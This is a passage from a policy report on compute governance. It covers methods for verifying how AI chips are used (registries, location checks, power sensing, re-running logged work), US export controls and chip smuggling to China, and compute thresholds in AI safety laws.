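Monitoring compute is less useful once a model exists, because a single copy can run on a small number of chips and officials may never find every copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for overseeing development as well as use, and for leaving small-scale computing alone. They also warn that compute governance could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they disagree about which of the policies they describe are desirable.

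### What a monitor has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a company or country first declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors then have to confirm that the work took place as declared and that the resulting models meet the agreed rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work, both in data centres they know about and in ones they don't.

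Evidence could come from six layers: security features inside the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every obstacle they had identified. They still expect that operators could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it had not been through formal peer review.

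In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) started from the agreements that states might want and asked how to verify each. They made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, according to IAPS's summary, and such assumptions are the right test for a deal between rivals.

### Counting and locating chips

Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and whenever it changes hands. Because few firms make these chips, a registry of new ones could start from the manufacturers' sales records and would need no new technology. But it would not necessarily show who is using a chip, since the owner may rent it by the hour to a customer in another country.

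Registry entries also need checking, and one way is to test a chip's location remotely. In a typical design, a trusted server sends a message that only the chip holding a particular secret key can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The method can therefore show roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building, and it fails if someone extracts the key.

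Registries and location checks are both at an early stage. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that researchers are still studying whether the two methods are feasible. A United Nations brief (2025) gives a more confident assessment, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. That seems reasonable for newly made chips, since their sales records already exist.

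### Telling training from other work

The physical traces of a chip's work, unlike its location, can indicate whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training repeats three stages: the chip runs the model on some data, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and updates the weights. Inference, or running a finished model, uses only the first stage. The second stage takes about twice as much computation as the first. The third mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power draw dips briefly.

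Rahman and Tajdari used the cheapest sensors available, the ones already built into Nvidia's GPUs, which measure power draw, temperature, memory use and so on. They logged nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It recognised training with 98.2% accuracy.

They then alternated between disguising training and improving the detector for five rounds. The detector's average accuracy stayed above 92% against kinds of disguise it had not seen, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. Training spread across several chips was easier to recognise, with accuracy of 99.6% or higher. This is encouraging because frontier models train on thousands of chips at once, though the largest group in the experiments had eight.

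The operator's own software passes these readings on, so they are weak evidence unless the chip also has hardware that prevents forgery. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. It also caught three of four unfamiliar ways of disguising a workload at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time at first, but at least 98% after the team added a rule to detect the dip in current when the weights update.

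These results partly answer an earlier doubt. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that many simple classifiers would be easy to fool if a developer accepted, say, 20% slower training, as a determined one could. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69% and still mostly failed. However, they devised these disguises themselves, and a state laboratory with more time might find better ones.

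Scher and Thiergart also described a check that does not require predicting how unapproved work will be disguised. Inspectors record a chip's power draw while it does approved work, and later flag anything that departs from the recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU with a small language model. Kimpson trained the monitor only on permitted work. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

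The check works only if the original recording covers all the permitted work and contains no training. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording entirely, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip did that work, so inspectors would notice the mistake. It is more dangerous if the operator runs some training while the inspectors record, because the monitor can learn to treat it as permitted and raise no alarm later. Inspectors can test the monitor on work they know to be training, but in one such case it passed that test and still missed disguised training. Inspectors would therefore need control of the machine during the recording as well as a sensor on the cable.

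Even a low rate of false alarms on one chip adds up to many alarms across a data centre. One false alarm every 8.8 hours, repeated on 10,000 chips, would be about 27,000 alarms a day. The rate comes from a single alarm, so the real figure could be very different. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms, because a large training run makes thousands of chips work in step. This would work less well if an unusual but innocent program triggered alarms on every chip that ran it.

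A single meter on the building's electricity supply would avoid the need for a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that training produces as chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. The rhythm drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, so they adapted a sonar method that follows a changing frequency. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.

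A day contains 288 such observations, so a compliant data centre would still set off about three false alarms a day. When the observations were combined over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same performance by 93–267%. But the simulated power data came from a model of a data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

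### Checking records by re-running work

Inspectors need a record of the computation and a way to check it, because they cannot determine from power readings whether a company served customers with the model it declared.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. A secret key inside the chip signs each measurement, so altering the log later invalidates the signature. Businesses want similar records for their own reasons. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing, announced TRACE, an open format developed with AMD, Intel and others for signed evidence of what software an AI system ran and which rules governed it. A common format would make logs easier to audit, but it would not make them trustworthy if the chip is insecure.

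A genuine signature does not prove that the operator described the work correctly. Inspectors can test the descriptions by choosing log entries at random, running the same model on the same input, and comparing the results. If 1% of entries are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The number of checks does not depend on the size of the log, so re-running can take little compute even for a very large company. If 0.1% of entries are false, the same chance of finding one requires about 3,000 checks.

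But the results have to be comparable, and language models often give slightly different numbers when they repeat a calculation. Computers round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine rounds every sum to a whole number, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 10, but 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 11. AI chips round much more finely, but the order of their sums changes with how many customers' requests they process together.

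Engineers have largely solved the problem of reproducing inference results exactly on matching equipment. *DiFR* (2025) reports that with suitable software and fixed hardware, an inspector can re-run a model once and check for an exact match. Without those conditions, the inspector has to compare results statistically and allow for innocent differences. *Vosti* (2026) presents a complete inference system that gives bit-for-bit identical results however the server groups its requests. It runs at speeds comparable to commercial systems when most of the work is generating text, so a company would lose little by using it for that.

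Re-running training is less developed. An inspector would repeat selected parts of a training run from saved copies of the model, which requires access to the weights and training data. Code and data could be designed to pass a partial re-run while concealing something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

### Looking for what is missing

An operator hiding a training run would leave it out of the log, so inspectors also need an independent estimate of how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could compare the electricity bill with the declared work.

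Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this comparison could reveal. Power draw is the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overheads such as cooling. The meter shows only the total, and some kinds of arithmetic use far less energy than others, so the same reading can come from a few energy-intensive operations or many low-energy ones.

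Their measure, β, is the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity in the declared type of arithmetic. Hidden work needs both unexplained energy and spare time on the chip, so the smaller of the two sets the limit. With their measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, and *h* for the fraction of capacity that declared work uses, the limits are roughly:

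- Energy: 2.14*h* + 0.26
- Spare time: 2 × (1 − *h*)

More declared work makes unexplained energy use easier to hide but leaves less time for hidden work. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where β = 1.16. In this worst case, the meter could miss more computing than the machine's entire declared capacity, because hidden work may use a simpler type of arithmetic that runs twice as fast. At *h* = 0.9, β falls to 0.2, so a busy machine is much easier to check than a half-idle one.

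These limits assume that everything favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide 0.41, so the weakness is not just theoretical. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, β falls to as low as 0.059. Re-running work and measuring power are therefore much stronger together than separately.

These studies have overlapping authors. Baker led the six-layer report and co-wrote both power studies with Kimpson, and Kulp worked on the six-layer report and the cable-probe experiment. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence, but the researchers' willingness to publish a figure as unfavourable as 1.16 is a reason to trust their measurements.

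A different approach is to make large training runs physically impossible on certain chips. Sastry and colleagues mention limiting the connections between chips, since chips in a large run have to exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that uses specialised networking equipment, inspections and security cameras. They think it may be among the most effective if governments need verification soon, because the technology exists. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a fuller design that combines network taps, repeated calculations and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

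This equipment helps only with data centres that inspectors have already found. To find others, Baker and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

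The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, has proposed a more modest first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants frontier developers to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and inference for customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Public disclosure would be useful but is not essential. CSET says many large companies already track compute by project, and it recommends common accounting standards so that outsiders can compare the totals.

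Auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute in use. An invented company with 100,000 identical chips shows why both are necessary:

| Use of chips | Reported | 8,000 mislabelled | 20,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50,000 | 42,000 | 50,000 |
| AI research | 30,000 | 38,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety research | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
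| Other and idle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| AI research share | 30% | 38% | 41.7% |

Counting chips would not expose the mislabelled ones, because the total is correct. The hidden chips appear in no log, so re-running the declared work would not expose them.

Hidden capacity matters more under a tight limit. Lifland gives the example of capping AI research at 10% of a company's compute. If this company reported 10,000 research chips and hid another 5,000, the true share would rise only to 14.3%, but the company would be using 50% more research compute than the cap allows. Even the best result for power measurement would be too imprecise here, because if β = 0.059 held for the whole company, the measurement could miss the equivalent of 5,900 chips, more than half the permitted amount. A cap on the share also lets research grow with the company. If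 the total doubled to 200,000 chips, the company could double its research compute and still comply.

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips depends on these disclosures, including proposals that do not mention compute. For example, to enforce Amodei's proposed delay before a developer uses a new model in research, auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal chips were running the model. They would also have to check that the company was not getting the same help from a version released to customers or from another company's model. A rule that requires only safeguards has a similar problem, because the company could switch them off on unmonitored chips. If a company that fails to meet the safeguards has to stop training, auditors must be able to check that it has stopped.

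Lifland's other argument is that if governments delay large training runs while researchers keep improving their algorithms, the unused improvements will build up into what he calls a software overhang. If each year's improvements doubled what a given amount of compute can achieve, a two-year delay would end with a fourfold jump when training resumed. Rivals could also steal the unused improvements during the delay. Lifland therefore wants to slow research on algorithms too, and a cap on research compute is a way to do that.

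The overhang argument is sound if algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute for experiments. The cap would slow progress less if good ideas from a few people matter more. Automated research strengthens the argument, because AI systems that do research need chips to run as well as to carry out experiments.

It also makes the auditors' work harder. An AI agent doing research runs inference, just like one answering a customer. The detectors tested so far sort work into training, inference and other computing, so they would put both agents in the same category. Separating safety research from other AI research is harder still, since the same experiment may serve both. Auditors would need to see project records and samples of the work, and the categories would need definitions that a company could not easily interpret loosely. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the overall argument.

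### Objections and replies

Companies and governments will resist any monitor that might expose model weights or customers' data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would let each side confirm that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make this possible. Power readings contain no code or data, but they can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

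Inspectors could reduce this risk by recording less. The detector Gargiulo and Kulp used lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings 256-fold, so a slower sensor that reveals less might be enough. The analysis could also run in a sealed cluster that both sides have inspected and that releases only a verdict. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure that still needs to be built.

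Efficiency gains are a more lasting problem. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 310 in five years, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models are dangerous even though they need little compute. Monitoring can still cover whoever reaches a new ability first, since the developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms. This gives everyone else some time to prepare before the ability spreads. How much time they have depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, so this argument supports monitoring as a temporary measure.

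Some AI compute is also scattered outside the giant data centres. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker who searches the world for spare capacity and found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Small clusters like this are useful mainly for training or adapting smaller models. A developer could try to split a larger run between several cloud providers, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that this is detectable if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Research agents are easier to scatter than a training run because each needs only a few chips and rarely has to communicate with the others. Dispersal is therefore a greater problem for a cap on research compute than for a limit on large training runs.

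Chips already sold may be missing from any registry and lack secure meters. Inspectors can add outside sensors and some network taps to existing equipment, but Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing if a scheme relies on features inside them. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, today's chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but that could still be enough for a dangerous project, especially if efficiency improves at the same time. The AI Futures Project expects that investigators could find nearly all existing chips, but nobody has tried.

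### What could be ready, and when

The times below are rough judgements based on the state of the tests, and assume that companies cooperate.

| Part | Evidence so far | When | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of compute shares | Companies already keep internal records | Within a year | Common definitions, a small audit team, access to logs and staff |
| Registry of new chips | Manufacturers have sales records | About a year | Legal power to collect the records, a modest office |
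| Whistleblowing and interviews | Used in other fields | Within a year | Legal protection, access to staff |
| Re-running inference | Working software | Trial within a year | Model weights, matching chips, a secure room |
| Power sensors | Single chips and simulations | Trial within a year, dependable use in several | A working data centre and continuous physical access |
| Location checks | Feasibility studies | One to three years | Trusted servers, help from chip makers |
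| Re-running training | Unsolved research problems | Several years | Research grants, access to weights and training data |
| Network taps and sealed clusters | Designs | Several years | Manufacturing, and security testing by both sides |
| Forgery-proof meters in chips | Some security features in use | Several years | New chip designs and gradual replacement of old chips |

The experiments so far have been cheap. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 hours of GPU time, which would cost a few hundred dollars at a few dollars an hour. A full-scale trial would cost much more. None of these studies includes a budget for one, but RAND's estimates for weight security suggest that a specially secured facility would cost at least tens of millions of dollars.

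The next round of tests is limited more by access to data centres than by money. So far, researchers have worked with single chips, groups of up to eight, and simulated buildings. A developer could let them put sensors on part of a working data centre for a few months while a separate team, paid for each success, tries to hide work from them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and adversarial testing of this kind. Such a trial would measure the false-alarm rate across thousands of chips and how much hidden computing the methods miss when inspectors use them together.

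## Chip controls and compute thresholds in practice

Laboratory tests can show whether a method of monitoring chips works, but not whether a government will use it. Rules already in force are better evidence of what governments will do. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that include training-compute thresholds.

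Such a rule can fail because the tool does not work, because the agency responsible lacks staff and money, or because the government does not want to enforce it. These failures may look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. For example, an agency without inspectors would not benefit from a better sensor, and hiring more inspectors would not help if a minister will not act on what they find.

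### What the chip controls require

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to obtain American exports and will probably not get one.

BIS has already had to change its definition of a restricted chip. The rules of 7 October 2022 were based on a chip's computing performance and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. To comply, Nvidia then developed the H800, which had slower connections. A year after the original rules, BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and adopted performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

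Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS considers diversion more likely there.

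The limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that work as one. As Holland & Knight describe the limit, a company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently stay below it. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for a large training run, but much less so for AI research agents, which are easier to spread across sites.

### How many chips reach China

There are only estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and measures computing power in H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for undetected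 smuggling, Epoch estimated a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute. Its figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, so the smuggled share could be from a fifth to more than half.

Trade statistics offer a separate check on smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold gap is a good reason to investigate, although customs records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

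Most of the known trade in export-restricted chips seems to pass through a few large buyers. Kondi (2026) used public records to trace three routes in *Covert Compute*, a report for the non-profit C4ADS. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and in the second, $13.4 million of chips passed through other Asian countries between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The third route was much larger and involved the hidden ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

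In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and $510 million worth of them went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes the prosecutors' allegation that the defendants deceived inspectors by putting substitute servers in place for audits and moving identification labels onto them. The article also reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China holds more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, which could mean 1.5 million chips or more.

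Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involve less than half of one per cent of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Those cases include only the smugglers who were caught. Nvidia also compares the diverted chips with the tens of millions of its GPUs in approved countries. If that total were 20 million, 660,000 smuggled chips would be about 3% of it but could still be a third of what China has.

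These figures exclude rented chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Legal sales of the H200

Some powerful chips could go to China with permission. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began to review each application. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

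- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

BIS can check the first three conditions with records and tests inside the United States. The last condition depends largely on a company in China, and BIS has little control over a chip once it is there. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The January rule had not lifted the restrictions on the university.

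China discourages companies from buying American AI chips to help domestic makers such as Huawei, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

### A crackdown approved three times

President Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China in May, August and November 2026, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time and warned at the last meeting that the measures would start a trade war. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick about the delay and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

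Reuters noted, in a report carried by The Business Times as *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, that by 12 November the United States had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. This part of the story does not depend on anonymous sources.

Soon afterwards, on 23 November, the department added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six companies linked to it to the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company says it obeys the law. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

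The crackdown came late and remains partial. Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding off on action against more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

On 9 November BIS also suspended its Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, to match an extension of the trade truce with China, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule would address hidden ownership by extending the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones.

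### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden country. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

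The act leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. A version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Timed signals from the chip would satisfy the requirement, but so would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who expects one can prepare. The alleged label-swapping in the Supermicro case supports this argument.

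Opponents have questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can report where its processors are.

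That makes it hard to argue that location reports are infeasible, although one could still argue that a determined smuggler could falsify them. If the act passes, officials will need a comparison of the permitted mechanisms' cost, accuracy and resistance to cheating. This research would therefore have a more definite audience and deadline than most projects in AI governance.

### Have the controls worked?

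Supporters argue that the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) concluded that China's domestic chips were insufficient for training at the largest scale, because the supply was divided among many developers and defect rates were high. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the proposed export of Nvidia's B30A would give Chinese laboratories supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. The smuggling is also evidence that the chips are hard to replace, since buyers would have little reason to accept the legal risk if local chips were as good.

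The controls may also have diplomatic value. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would put the United States in a better position if it ever sought a treaty on AI, and Fist and colleagues make a similar case for extending the American lead.

Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

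Huawei's growth is only limited evidence that export controls pushed China to replace American chips. The number of accelerators does not show how powerful they are, and rising demand for AI chips everywhere could explain some of the growth. China also restricted imports of the H200 after Washington agreed to sell it, so lifting controls did not end the substitution. But four years of controls may have already convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers. If so, a later change of policy would not undo the effect.

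The harm to cooperation is harder to measure. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The controls did not prevent the September agreement to hold talks on AI. So far, though, the clearest example of their use in bargaining is the delay of the Affiliates Rule, which accompanied a trade truce, not a safety agreement. Advocates of using controls as leverage also need to say which ones they would give up. If Washington means to keep a restriction permanently to preserve its lead, it cannot offer to lift it in return for China slowing down.

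### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also used compute to decide which developers a safety law should cover. The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Law | Training compute | Company's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Not considered |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the fullest duties |
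| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing for serious dangers. California applies some duties to every developer of a model above its threshold and reserves others for those with high revenue. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies began registering in November.

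Compute is easy to use in a law because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The number of operations is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. By the same method, the 750 rented chips in the November export rule would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

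Unlike training compute, a dangerous ability can't be calculated with a formula. Officials would have to agree on a test, wait for the developer to train the model and then argue about the result. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

The efficiency gains that limit compute monitoring also make this filter go out of date. Published estimates of these gains range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on what researchers measure. If a given ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ in about two years and one month at the slower rate, and in less than seven months at the faster one. A legislature could keep up with the slower rate by revising its threshold every couple of years, but could hardly keep up with the faster one.

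New models do not always use more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so the drop may be temporary. But developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more compute when it responds, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

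A fixed threshold can become too broad as well as too narrow. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁵ operations, including models that are no longer remarkable. A revenue test spares small developers, and accountants already check revenue. But it doesn't catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. And if a rule requires developers to exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales would escape the fullest duties.

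The laws allow some updating. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Researchers could propose a rule for when to revise a threshold, such as when models below it begin to pass a particular test of hacking or biological skill.

### Which cause of failure the record supports

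The cases point to different weaknesses, and some to more than one:

| Case | Best-supported cause | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through intermediaries | Weak tools and limited means | Tests of location checks, surprise inspections, analysis of trade data |
| Renting chips abroad before November 2026 | A gap in the rules | Ways to identify a data centre's real customers |
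| No new Entity List entries for a year | Unwillingness | Studies of who can delay action, and of legal deadlines |
| H200 sales | A deliberate change of policy | Estimates of how such sales affect the American lead |
| Ageing training thresholds | A tool that wears out | Rules for updating, and tests to use beside compute |

The case for more resources is strongest for smuggling. BIS had about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to run controls on all kinds of exports. Megaspeed alone bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald. A single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, and one person can't visit sites across a dozen countries often or without warning. Money is not the only constraint, though, since Juniewicz and C4ADS found suspicious patterns in records that a few BIS analysts could have examined.

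A lack of resources does not explain the gap in the Entity List. A listing requires a decision by officials from several departments, a notice in the Federal Register, and evidence of risk rather than proof of a crime. BIS listed seven companies 18 days after Trump's third approval, during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. The bureau had received no additional staff in that time. The November rule on rented chips supports the same reading. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls.

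Unwillingness to act is not always a mistake, since an official who delays a listing to protect a trade truce may be weighing real costs. A researcher who disagrees would need to address those costs instead of offering a better way to find chips. Legal deadlines could help where the delay has no such justification. The Chip Security Act contains one, but the AI Diffusion Rule shows the risk of relying on rules alone. The rule, published in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

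Compute monitoring is also harder for export controls than for most of its other uses, because the receiving country's government doesn't want to help and American officials have few powers there. A frontier developer in California that has to report how it allocates its chips already keeps the records and can be taken to court. Under an agreement with China, both governments would have promised to admit inspectors. Smuggling rates are therefore a poor guide to how many chips these schemes would miss. The stalled crackdown is still relevant to all of them, because a government may choose not to act on the violations that monitoring finds.

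## Standards, audits and company commitments in practice

Standards and audits mostly require companies to document what they already claim to do. Legislators have found them easier to support than export controls, which depend on officials willing to confront foreign governments and powerful companies. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had written standards, audits or incident reports into law, and the leading developers had made further promises of their own. Most of these measures are too new to show whether they change what companies do.

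### How a European standard is written

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets general duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and relies on standards for the technical detail. The European Commission described how such standards come about in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The usual steps are:

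1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard covering particular articles of a law.
2. National standards bodies appoint experts to a committee, and its working groups draft the text.
3. The organisation opens the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
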